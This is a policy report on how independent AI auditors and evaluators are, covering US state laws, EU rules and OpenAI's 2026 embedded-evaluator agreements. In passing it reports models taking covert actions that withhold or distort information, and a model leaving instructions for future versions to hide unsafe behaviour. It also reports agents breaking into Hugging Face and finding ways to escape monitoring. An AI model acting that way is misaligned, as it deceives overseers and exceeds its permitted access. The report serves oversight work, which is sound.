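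Unlike a customer, an accreditation body can compare an auditor's files on different clients, so it might notice copying of the kind alleged at Delve.

Common ownership is harder to detect through accreditation. Each certifier applies separately, and the conflict-of-interest rules in ISO/IEC 42006 concern a certifier's relationship with its clients. Two certifiers with the same secret owner could seek accreditation in different countries, and each accreditation body would examine only one of them. Accreditation bodies could reduce this risk by recording certifiers' ultimate owners in a shared database, much as CertSearch already collects certificates from many countries.

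### The risk of fixing the rules too early

Accreditation requires agreement on what a competent auditor does, which AI evaluators have not reached. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) warns that certifying audit methods now could imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to update those methods. If every accredited auditor had to use the same methods, they could also become more likely to make the same errors.

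Cost is another concern. The roadmap cites a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the expense. Requirements that are reasonable for a large certifier could be impossible for a small evaluator to meet. For example, a university group probably couldn't afford insurance in proportion to the turnover of a leading AI company.

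The American evidence makes this worry harder to dismiss. DeFond and Lennox's findings suggest that investors could do without most of the 600 auditors that left, but those of Fargher and colleagues suggest that many were small firms no worse than their replacements. Such a loss would matter more in AI auditing, which has far fewer firms.

A certifier works under a contract with its client, but some of the most useful criticism comes from people who test a released model without the company's permission. If customers accepted only accredited reports, Marlow could dismiss these critics' work without answering it. Accreditation could help critics who manage to get it, though, because Marlow would find it harder to call them incompetent.

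The UK government considered three ways to improve AI assurance, which includes auditing: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular methods such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. In September 2025 it chose to start with individuals, judging the market "not yet mature enough" to benefit fully from the other two. At the time, no organisation that issued certificates of competence in AI assurance was accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body.

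By June 2026 the government had set up a consortium, initially for one year, to prepare for the new profession. Its tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and work out what information companies should give them. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the founding members include BCS (the professional body for IT), UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research organisation). The trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group. None of the founding members specialises in testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so the consortium will need to find that expertise elsewhere.

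Professional registration could discourage auditors from distorting findings if they risked losing the right to practise. A voluntary code is a much weaker deterrent unless customers insist on auditors who follow it. But registration would assess people individually, so Alder, Birch and Cedar could each employ registered auditors and still have the same owner.

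## What do AI laws require of an auditor's identity and independence?

A voluntary code like the one planned in the UK applies only to auditors who sign up, but Illinois, California and the European Union have put rules about AI auditors into law. Most of these rules concern ties between an auditor and the company it checks. They would stop Marlow from getting its report from a firm it owns, but they give regulators little reason to notice that Alder, Birch and Cedar have the same owner.

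### Illinois: a yearly audit for the largest developers

California and New York already had laws requiring the largest AI developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment", because the developers decide how much outside checking to promise.

Illinois made the audit itself compulsory with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. It appears to be the first state to require audits of companies like Marlow. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes SB 315 as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit, but New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 also requires audits, which check automated hiring tools for some kinds of discrimination.

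The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the law's safety requirements. These requirements include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor would therefore check whether Marlow ran the safety tests promised in its plan. The auditor would not have to run its own tests, so it could miss the split requests if Marlow's plan did not cover them.

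The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with "appropriate redactions" and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

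Even with a fixed fee, Alder would want Marlow to hire it again. The audit rules set no limit on how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, whereas Gujarat allowed only three in a row.

The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may insist that the auditor read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but they make it harder for a second auditor to check the work, because the first may have kept little evidence.

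Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Only the Attorney General can enforce them. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developers the law covers.

### California's designated auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme in which the state's Government Operations Agency designates expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". No AI company has to hire an auditor, designated or not. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria for designation.

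When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider whether an auditor has enough expert staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. The auditor must not depend on that company or its affiliates for its operations or management. The company may pay the auditor "reasonable market rates", but not an amount that depends on the findings. Capping fees at market rates should make it harder to hide a bribe in an inflated fee, though the market rate may be hard to determine with so few auditors.

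Applicants must also describe the benchmarks, technologies and methods they plan to use, which could help the agency spot the risk of correlated errors. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all planned to score conversations with the same language model, the agency could see this in their applications before any of them audited Marlow. However, the law does not require the agency to compare applications.

Once designated, an auditor must report every year to the agency and the state legislature. The report must summarise the auditor's methods and describe any changes to its governance policies or funding that affect its independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing auditors, and these must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping.

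### California's register

The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 to register with the same agency first. Each auditor gets a unique number and must show it on all advertising for these audits.

A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Marlow follows its published safety plan would probably count, because California requires the largest developers to have such a plan. Testing the model for split requests might not count if it was not part of such an audit, so an evaluator that only tests models may never have to register.

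Under the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must provide its business name, contact details, any accreditations and a description of its services and procedures to register. It does not have to name its owners, directors or funders. An earlier draft in the same source would have required the auditor's legal name and its physical address, if it had one. The change to "business name" matters because one company can trade under several names.

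The final law also has weaker rules on changing jobs. The earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they work on the audit. Alder's lead auditor could finish her work on Friday and ask Marlow for a job on Monday, which gives her a reason to be lenient. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had described amendments that would tighten these limits.

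In other ways the final law is stricter. The draft did not forbid job negotiations during the audit, so the lead auditor could have agreed then to join Marlow 13 months later. The draft also banned only financial interests in the auditee, and it exempted the audit fee. The final law bans any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, although a reasonable fee alone does not break this rule. The final law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work.

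A 12-month limit still applies to people who move from the auditee to the audit firm, but it is narrower than before. The firm may not assign someone who worked for the auditee in the previous 12 months if that person had a significant role in what the audit covers. A former Marlow salesperson could therefore join an audit of Marlow's safety team a month after leaving.

If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Removal could be a severe penalty, because the auditor could no longer sell covered audits. But the agency must first give the auditor a reasonable opportunity "to cure or contest the removal". If Alder could keep its registration by ending a forbidden relationship after someone discovered it, the penalty would do little to deter such relationships.

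The law does not require inspections or back-checks. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, so the chance of catching a bad auditor depends on who complains. Customers have little basis for complaining, since the auditor has to give its report only to the auditee. Alder's staff know more, and the law forbids Alder from stopping them from reporting violations or retaliating if they do.

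Licensed accountants must register too, but they can satisfy the rules on independence and report contents by following their own profession's standards, which saves them from having to follow two sets of rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, California's accountancy board investigates. But the charges against the accounting firm BF Borgers suggest that professional standards do not guarantee good conduct.

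### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public safety. A Code of Practice describes ways to do this, including using external evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Code is not legally binding, but that developers can use it to show compliance until formal standards exist.

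The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, wants to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to test for systemic risks and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but asked the AI Office to clarify several points, including how it would score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change.

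A score could be more useful than a pass or fail, because there are so few evaluators that rejecting everyone with a minor tie to the industry might leave nobody to do the work. But if the AI Office added the scores together, an evaluator's excellent technical skills could make up for a serious conflict of interest. Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposal to use the lowest grade would avoid this.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop says the discussion would not cover these experts. Separate rules for them came into force in August 2026.

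The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI developer. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer under evaluation, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because many of the people who know how to test these models have worked with the companies that build them.

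The developer can object to an expert, giving reasons. Marlow might use this right to try to keep out a strict evaluator, but the Commission may end an appointment because of an objection only if the objection clearly shows that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. The Commission also decides what access it needs, which can include the model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission is doing, which would make it harder for Marlow to learn which weaknesses the experts were testing for.

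European law already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The US government agency NTIA explains in *Ecosystem Requirements* that these auditors must be independent of the companies they audit and have no conflicts of interest with them. Whether they count as independent depends partly on what other services they sold to the company in the previous 12 months. This test addresses the temptation to soften a report to protect a larger consulting contract.

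### The rules side by side

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Experts appointed by the European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is identified | Everyone who worked on the audit | The designated organisation | Each registered auditor, by business name and number | Each appointed expert |
| Who may pay | The developer, but not according to the result | The assessed company, at market rates and not according to the result | The auditee may pay reasonable compensation | The Commission appoints them, and its independence rules do not mention fees |
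| Cooling-off | None in the audit rules | None in the law, but the agency could add one | Some former staff of the auditee must wait 12 months before auditing it; no wait for auditors who want to join the auditee | The Commission considers contracts from at least the past 12 months |
| Disclosure of owners and funders | Staff must disclose conflicts, but the auditor need not list its owners | Yearly report on relevant changes in funding | None | The Commission considers owners shared with AI developers, and experts declare their interests |
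| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | End of the appointment |

Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028, but California's agency isn't due to finish its criteria for choosing good auditors until then, and California's register may not open until a year later. The developers will therefore probably have to choose their first auditors without help from either California scheme.

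### Three auditors with one hidden owner

Suppose an investor secretly owns Alder, Birch and Cedar but has no stake in Marlow or any other AI company. One team runs one set of tests and writes three reports on Marlow.

Under AB 1405, each of the three firms could register under its own business name and receive its own number. The law does not limit how many auditors one person can own, and none of the three has a forbidden relationship with Marlow. Even if the agency found out that they had the same owner, it would have no grounds to remove them for it. A customer might take the separate numbers to mean that the state had checked that the firms were separate. The register must state that registration is not an endorsement, but that statement does not tell the customer that the firms share an owner. Because the register is public, a careful customer might notice that the firms' contact details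 or procedures matched.

Illinois requires only one audit a year, so the investor could offer Marlow a different firm each year. Alder could sign the report in 2028, Birch in 2029 and Cedar in 2030, and Marlow would appear to have satisfied three independent firms. The Attorney General might notice the same people on all three staff lists, unless Marlow had redacted the names. But sharing staff would not break the audit rules, and the investor could avoid suspicion by employing different people at each firm.

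The Commission would consider who owns each expert to find ties to AI developers. The investor in the three firms has no such ties, so the firms could pass. The AI Office's scoring and the rules for auditing online platforms have the same purpose.

SB 813 comes closest to catching the three firms, because the agency decides what information applicants must provide. It could ask every applicant to name its ultimate owners and then compare the answers. If the investor lied, the agency could treat that as a false statement in the application and remove all three firms. But the law doesn't require the agency to ask. Even if the agency asked, Marlow could still hire the same three firms without them being designated.

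If the secret owner is Marlow, however, all four sets of rules in the table give someone a reason to act. Owning its auditors would break the Illinois ban on financial interests and California's independence rules for registered auditors. It would also count against the firms if they applied for designation under SB 813. The Commission is probably the most likely to discover the connection, because it must consider ownership when it appoints an expert, whereas California's registration form does not mention owners. Any of these checks could fail if Marlow pays someone else to pose as the owner.

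Illinois already requires large, privately held AI developers to name everyone who owns at least 5% of them. If it required the same of auditors, the state could compare the two lists and find any investor with a large stake in both Marlow and Alder. It could also compare the auditors with each other and find a common owner of Alder, Birch and Cedar. The low threshold would make it harder to hide ownership by splitting it among several partners.

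### Objections and replies

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed California's SB 813 as premature because AI auditing methods are still developing. It argued that the state should first decide which uses of AI need an outside audit, and that official recognition could favour particular methods before anyone knows which work best.

The legislature had already met some of the group's objections in August 2026, when it dropped a proposed commission on AI standards and clarified that companies do not have to be audited. The final law also requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. And Illinois has now decided that the largest developers need audits, so someone will have to judge whether their auditors are good enough.

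The Alliance also complained that the law does not require auditors to have a minimum amount of experience, accreditation or independent proof that their methods work. This is a fair criticism of the text, though the agency could still include such requirements in its criteria. The Alliance would prefer California to rely on international standards and accreditation. The law does require the agency to follow existing professional standards where practicable. However, accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 would not solve the hidden-owner problem either.

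Another objection is that SB 813 could make voluntary audits compulsory in practice. If someone sues an AI company for harm, the court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, although the audit does not decide the case. The Alliance fears that companies will buy audits just to protect themselves. It wanted the law to say that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish fault. The final law says only that failing to follow a standard does not by itself create liability.

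This provision also makes a false audit more valuable. If a hospital sued Marlow over a cyberattack, Marlow could offer Alder's report as evidence that it had been careful. Marlow would gain more from Alder's silence, so the penalty needed to keep Alder honest would rise. But the hospital's lawyers could ask the court for Alder's records, and the lawsuit might reveal the hidden owner.

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argued that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. They also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI, which both face audits, supported the law. The 2028 start date gives auditors time to hire and train people. A firm can meet part of the competence requirement through experience working with outside AI safety specialists, but the law does not address where enough of those specialists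 will come from.

Opinion on California's register was similarly divided. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, and opposition from industry associations including TechCA. BABL AI, an AI auditing company, also supported an earlier version and argued that clear criteria would increase trust in audits. Established auditors may also benefit from rules that make it harder for rivals to enter the market. The law allows registration fees high enough to cover the scheme's running costs. If those were $1 million a year and 20 auditors registered, each might have to pay $50,000, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a university group.

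DLA Piper reports that a discussion draft in Congress would require large developers to hire verification organisations licensed and overseen by the federal government. This would combine Illinois's audit requirement with official approval of the auditor, as in SB 813. The state laws lack an ownership check, and a federal licence would include one only if Congress or the licensing agency added it.

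Advocates for people affected by AI worry that an audit can leave out the harm they care about most. They asked why New York City's law on hiring tools did not require audits for discrimination against disabled people. According to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), they were told that this would be too hard to measure. Disability covers many conditions, so a simple comparison of hiring rates could be misleading. But an employer could publish a favourable audit of a tool that unfairly rejects disabled applicants, even if the auditor was independent. AB 1405 would not prevent this, because it would require auditors to disclose what they failed to check within the audit's scope, but not what the scope left out.

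## How independent are the evaluators of the leading AI companies today?

Illinois will not require audits of the largest AI developers until 2028, and California's register may not open until 2029. Until then, each company decides which outside evaluators to admit and what they may see. The evaluators OpenAI chose in November 2026 are real, separate organisations, and some have published findings awkward for the company. But the evaluators need OpenAI's cooperation to do their work, and several have ties to the AI industry through investors, donors or former staff.

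### Who the evaluators are

OpenAI has relied on some of the same evaluators for years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and UK government institutes as outside testers of its o3 model. METR and Apollo are also two of the four assessors in the November 2026 agreements, along with Transluce and Goodfire.

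The non-profit METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and free usage, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR can test models without the developer's help once they are public, as it did with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025.

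Transluce's *Governance* describes the lab as an independent non-profit that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. Like METR, Transluce charges no fee for its assessment of OpenAI.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports on joint research with Apollo into "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers found this behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against it before acting, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Finding the behaviour in OpenAI's models was unflattering to the company, but Apollo also helped develop a remedy. If OpenAI still uses that remedy, Apollo's new assessment will partly cover its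 own work.

Goodfire, whose investors include Anthropic, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. ITPro and Mother Jones covered the November agreements but did not report whether OpenAI pays Goodfire or Apollo.

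The government institutes depend least on the industry for money because taxpayers fund them. But they test models under voluntary agreements, so a company could withdraw access. OpenAI gave CAISI, the US institute, early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped CAISI understand the product before finding vulnerabilities in it. A government may also want its country's AI companies to succeed.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

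OpenAI signed the four agreements on 16 November. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
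| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has disclosed its terms in some detail. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. There is some evidence of this risk. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

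Apollo gets code, data and training records and can query intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. Apollo would find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps to this, because Apollo cannot see what is withheld.

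OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wanted to raise a concern in confidence would therefore have little reason to go to Apollo.

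Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from the conversations it does have. For example, if an approved engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over which facts become public.

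OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the removals affect its findings. This is an improvement on a pilot in July and August, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61 pages while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

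METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides plan about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence decisions to release models.

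Some of these controls are reasonable. AI companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR works with several competing developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists company-managed devices, vetting and activity logs as measures an agreement could include. But it warns that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment or make it less credible. It recommends that evaluators agree on access before the review begins, so that a developer cannot restrict it after they find something worrying.

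Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Starting in 2028, Illinois auditors will have to answer a similar question.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Many AI safety researchers consider the November terms much weaker than that promise.

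Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. She compared the restriction to letting an employee discuss company information only with approved colleagues. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

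OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said these assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems.

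Both descriptions can be true. Apollo will see material that few outsiders have seen, but it will not be able to follow a lead wherever it goes, as an employee investigating the same question might. "Employee-like" is also a vague standard, since a large company may restrict what its own staff can see. METR suggested a more precise one in October, writing that outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, also objects that each assessor has different terms.

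OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that AI companies signed in September. NPR reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording does not mention employee-like access, so the November agreements could satisfy the accord's pledge without satisfying Altman's. thezvi thinks OpenAI's silence about Altman's pledge looks like a retreat, though he hopes he is wrong and that the pilots will lead to fuller access.

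Anthropic's promise is also hard to judge so far. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a sensitive subject shortly before the company planned to go public. The report is a sign that Anthropic lets outsiders examine important work, but it does not prove that they could see as much as a senior employee.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators.

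The employees were reportedly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. thezvi, who relays this reason, does not claim to know whether it was justified. A company is entitled to punish real breaches of confidentiality, including those by people who work on safety.

Three former OpenAI employees have criticized the company's approach to evaluators. Mikita Balesni wrote that, in his last week, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". All three believe the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

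These accounts do not establish that OpenAI dismissed anyone for helping evaluators. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's reason was sound. An engineer who is unsure what she may tell Apollo now has a strong incentive to say less, and Apollo will not know what she left out.

### What the evaluators ask of AI companies

The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations. Its open letter of 18 September 2026 sets five conditions for embedded evaluations, which the November terms meet only in part:

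- Evaluators should be independent, have full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings. METR and Transluce fit this description better than Goodfire, whose work for OpenAI thezvi compares to contract work.
- Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where their conclusions differ. OpenAI has admitted four, but it gave them mostly different questions, so readers will have few conclusions to compare.
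- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak promptly to the company's board. The company may remove information only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce can appeal to a board committee over redactions, but its public report will leave out internal-only models entirely.
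- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits intended to punish them, and funding that will continue if a company is unhappy with the results.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' data. This includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff. OpenAI's terms are furthest from this condition.

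The signatories include independent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of the evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio. These evaluators would benefit from better access and more secure funding, so their support is partly self-interested. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, since evaluators need both access and money to do useful work.

The letter recommends AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among its authors. All three organisations now use the standard, so readers judge them by rules they helped to write.

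AEF-1 calls for enough access, resources and freedom to carry out a credible evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators must at least be able to put their own questions to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests. They must also control the scope, the methods and how they present results.

Section 2.2 also requires the company under evaluation to have had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as a competitor's stake in the evaluator. A checklist item covers whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.

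These are minimum conditions, and OpenAI could meet many of them without keeping Altman's promise. Transluce's six weeks are 30 business days, more than the 20 that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. Apollo can question models directly, so it meets the minimum for access without being able to read Slack. It is less clear that evaluators control the scope of their work, since OpenAI agreed to less than METR had proposed.

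### Bak-Coleman's two critiques

In late 2026 Joe Bak-Coleman questioned the independence of the Forum's members in two blog posts. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes a pattern of shared money and staff. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. Those charities support evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman acknowledges exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

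Bak-Coleman gives the example of Rajiv Dattani, who is on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Another example is Page Hedley, who heads the Forum member Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview Philanthropy, a charity that Bak-Coleman links to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to draw his map of these connections and asked readers to report errors, so the sources he links for each connection are more reliable evidence than the map.

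METR and Transluce have one former adviser in common. This link matters most to someone who counts their reports as two separate opinions, because if the two organizations had the same blind spots, their reports would amount to fewer than two independent opinions. But one shared former adviser is weak evidence that they do, and OpenAI has given them different tasks.

People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In his second post, he argued that the standard has serious gaps. He imagined an evaluator whose sister owns shares in the company, whose funding comes from an investor in the company, and who receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation. He argued that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

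His objection to the employment question is persuasive. It asks only about simultaneous work, so an evaluator can truthfully answer "no" the day after leaving the company or the day before joining it. Rules elsewhere look further back. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist still recorded "no" for simultaneous employment.
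- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and contributed to the company's published safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. His former job does not appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.

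These cases differ. METR itself disclosed the job talks in the assessment, which is where Bak-Coleman learned of them, even though the checklist had no question about them. Hewitt may have been reviewing his own work, though persuasion and mental health are different subjects. The post that Bak-Coleman cites for Cunningham's move dates from September 2025, about five months before the period the report covers. A question about the last two years would have captured the move and taken a minute to answer.

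Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic could each finance an evaluator of the other without breaking that clause. He compares this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's first large funding round in April 2025, and OpenAI appointed Goodfire as an assessor 19 months later. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small stake might give it none. It is also unclear whether Goodfire would benefit more from harsh or favorable findings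 about OpenAI. Anthropic might welcome harsh findings about a rival, but OpenAI recently wanted to buy Goodfire, so Goodfire might prefer to stay on good terms with it.

Two further objections are harder to resolve with a disclosure form. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 does not require donors to reveal their stakes in AI companies and cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Adan and colleagues cite a similar argument by Meredith Whittaker, that researchers who depend on industry resources may avoid findings that could lead to the loss of those resources, even if nobody censors them. This bears on the honesty condition because even an unpaid evaluator can lose access. The letter's condition on retaliation is meant to address this, but a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

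### Do the ties bias the findings?

Bak-Coleman's evidence supports the claim that ties exist. The evaluators have disclosed many of them, and some are easy to check on their websites. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but his examples show opportunities for bias and don't include a case in which ties led an evaluator to soften its findings.

Credit rating agencies and auditors in Gujarat were more lenient when the companies they assessed chose and paid them, which gives some reason to worry about AI evaluators. This evidence applies best to evaluators that depend on companies for access, since OpenAI can decide whether to invite METR back. It applies less to donors, who may never see a draft. Donors who care mainly about catastrophic risks could push evaluators to exaggerate danger or neglect more ordinary harms.

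The evaluators have published unwelcome findings. In a pilot, METR and Redwood found several ways agents could have escaped OpenAI's monitoring or security restrictions. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, two of whom came from METR, published a critical account after only six days on site. Apollo's joint research reported deceptive behaviour in OpenAI's models.

These reports are evidence that the evaluators don't simply say what companies want to hear, but they cannot rule out milder bias. OpenAI says it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards before the pilot report appeared, although METR and Redwood had not verified this. A flaw that has already been fixed harms a company less than a finding that would delay a product. METR's work on Anthropic is also ambiguous, because a report that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research may alarm safety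 researchers but could also attract investors.

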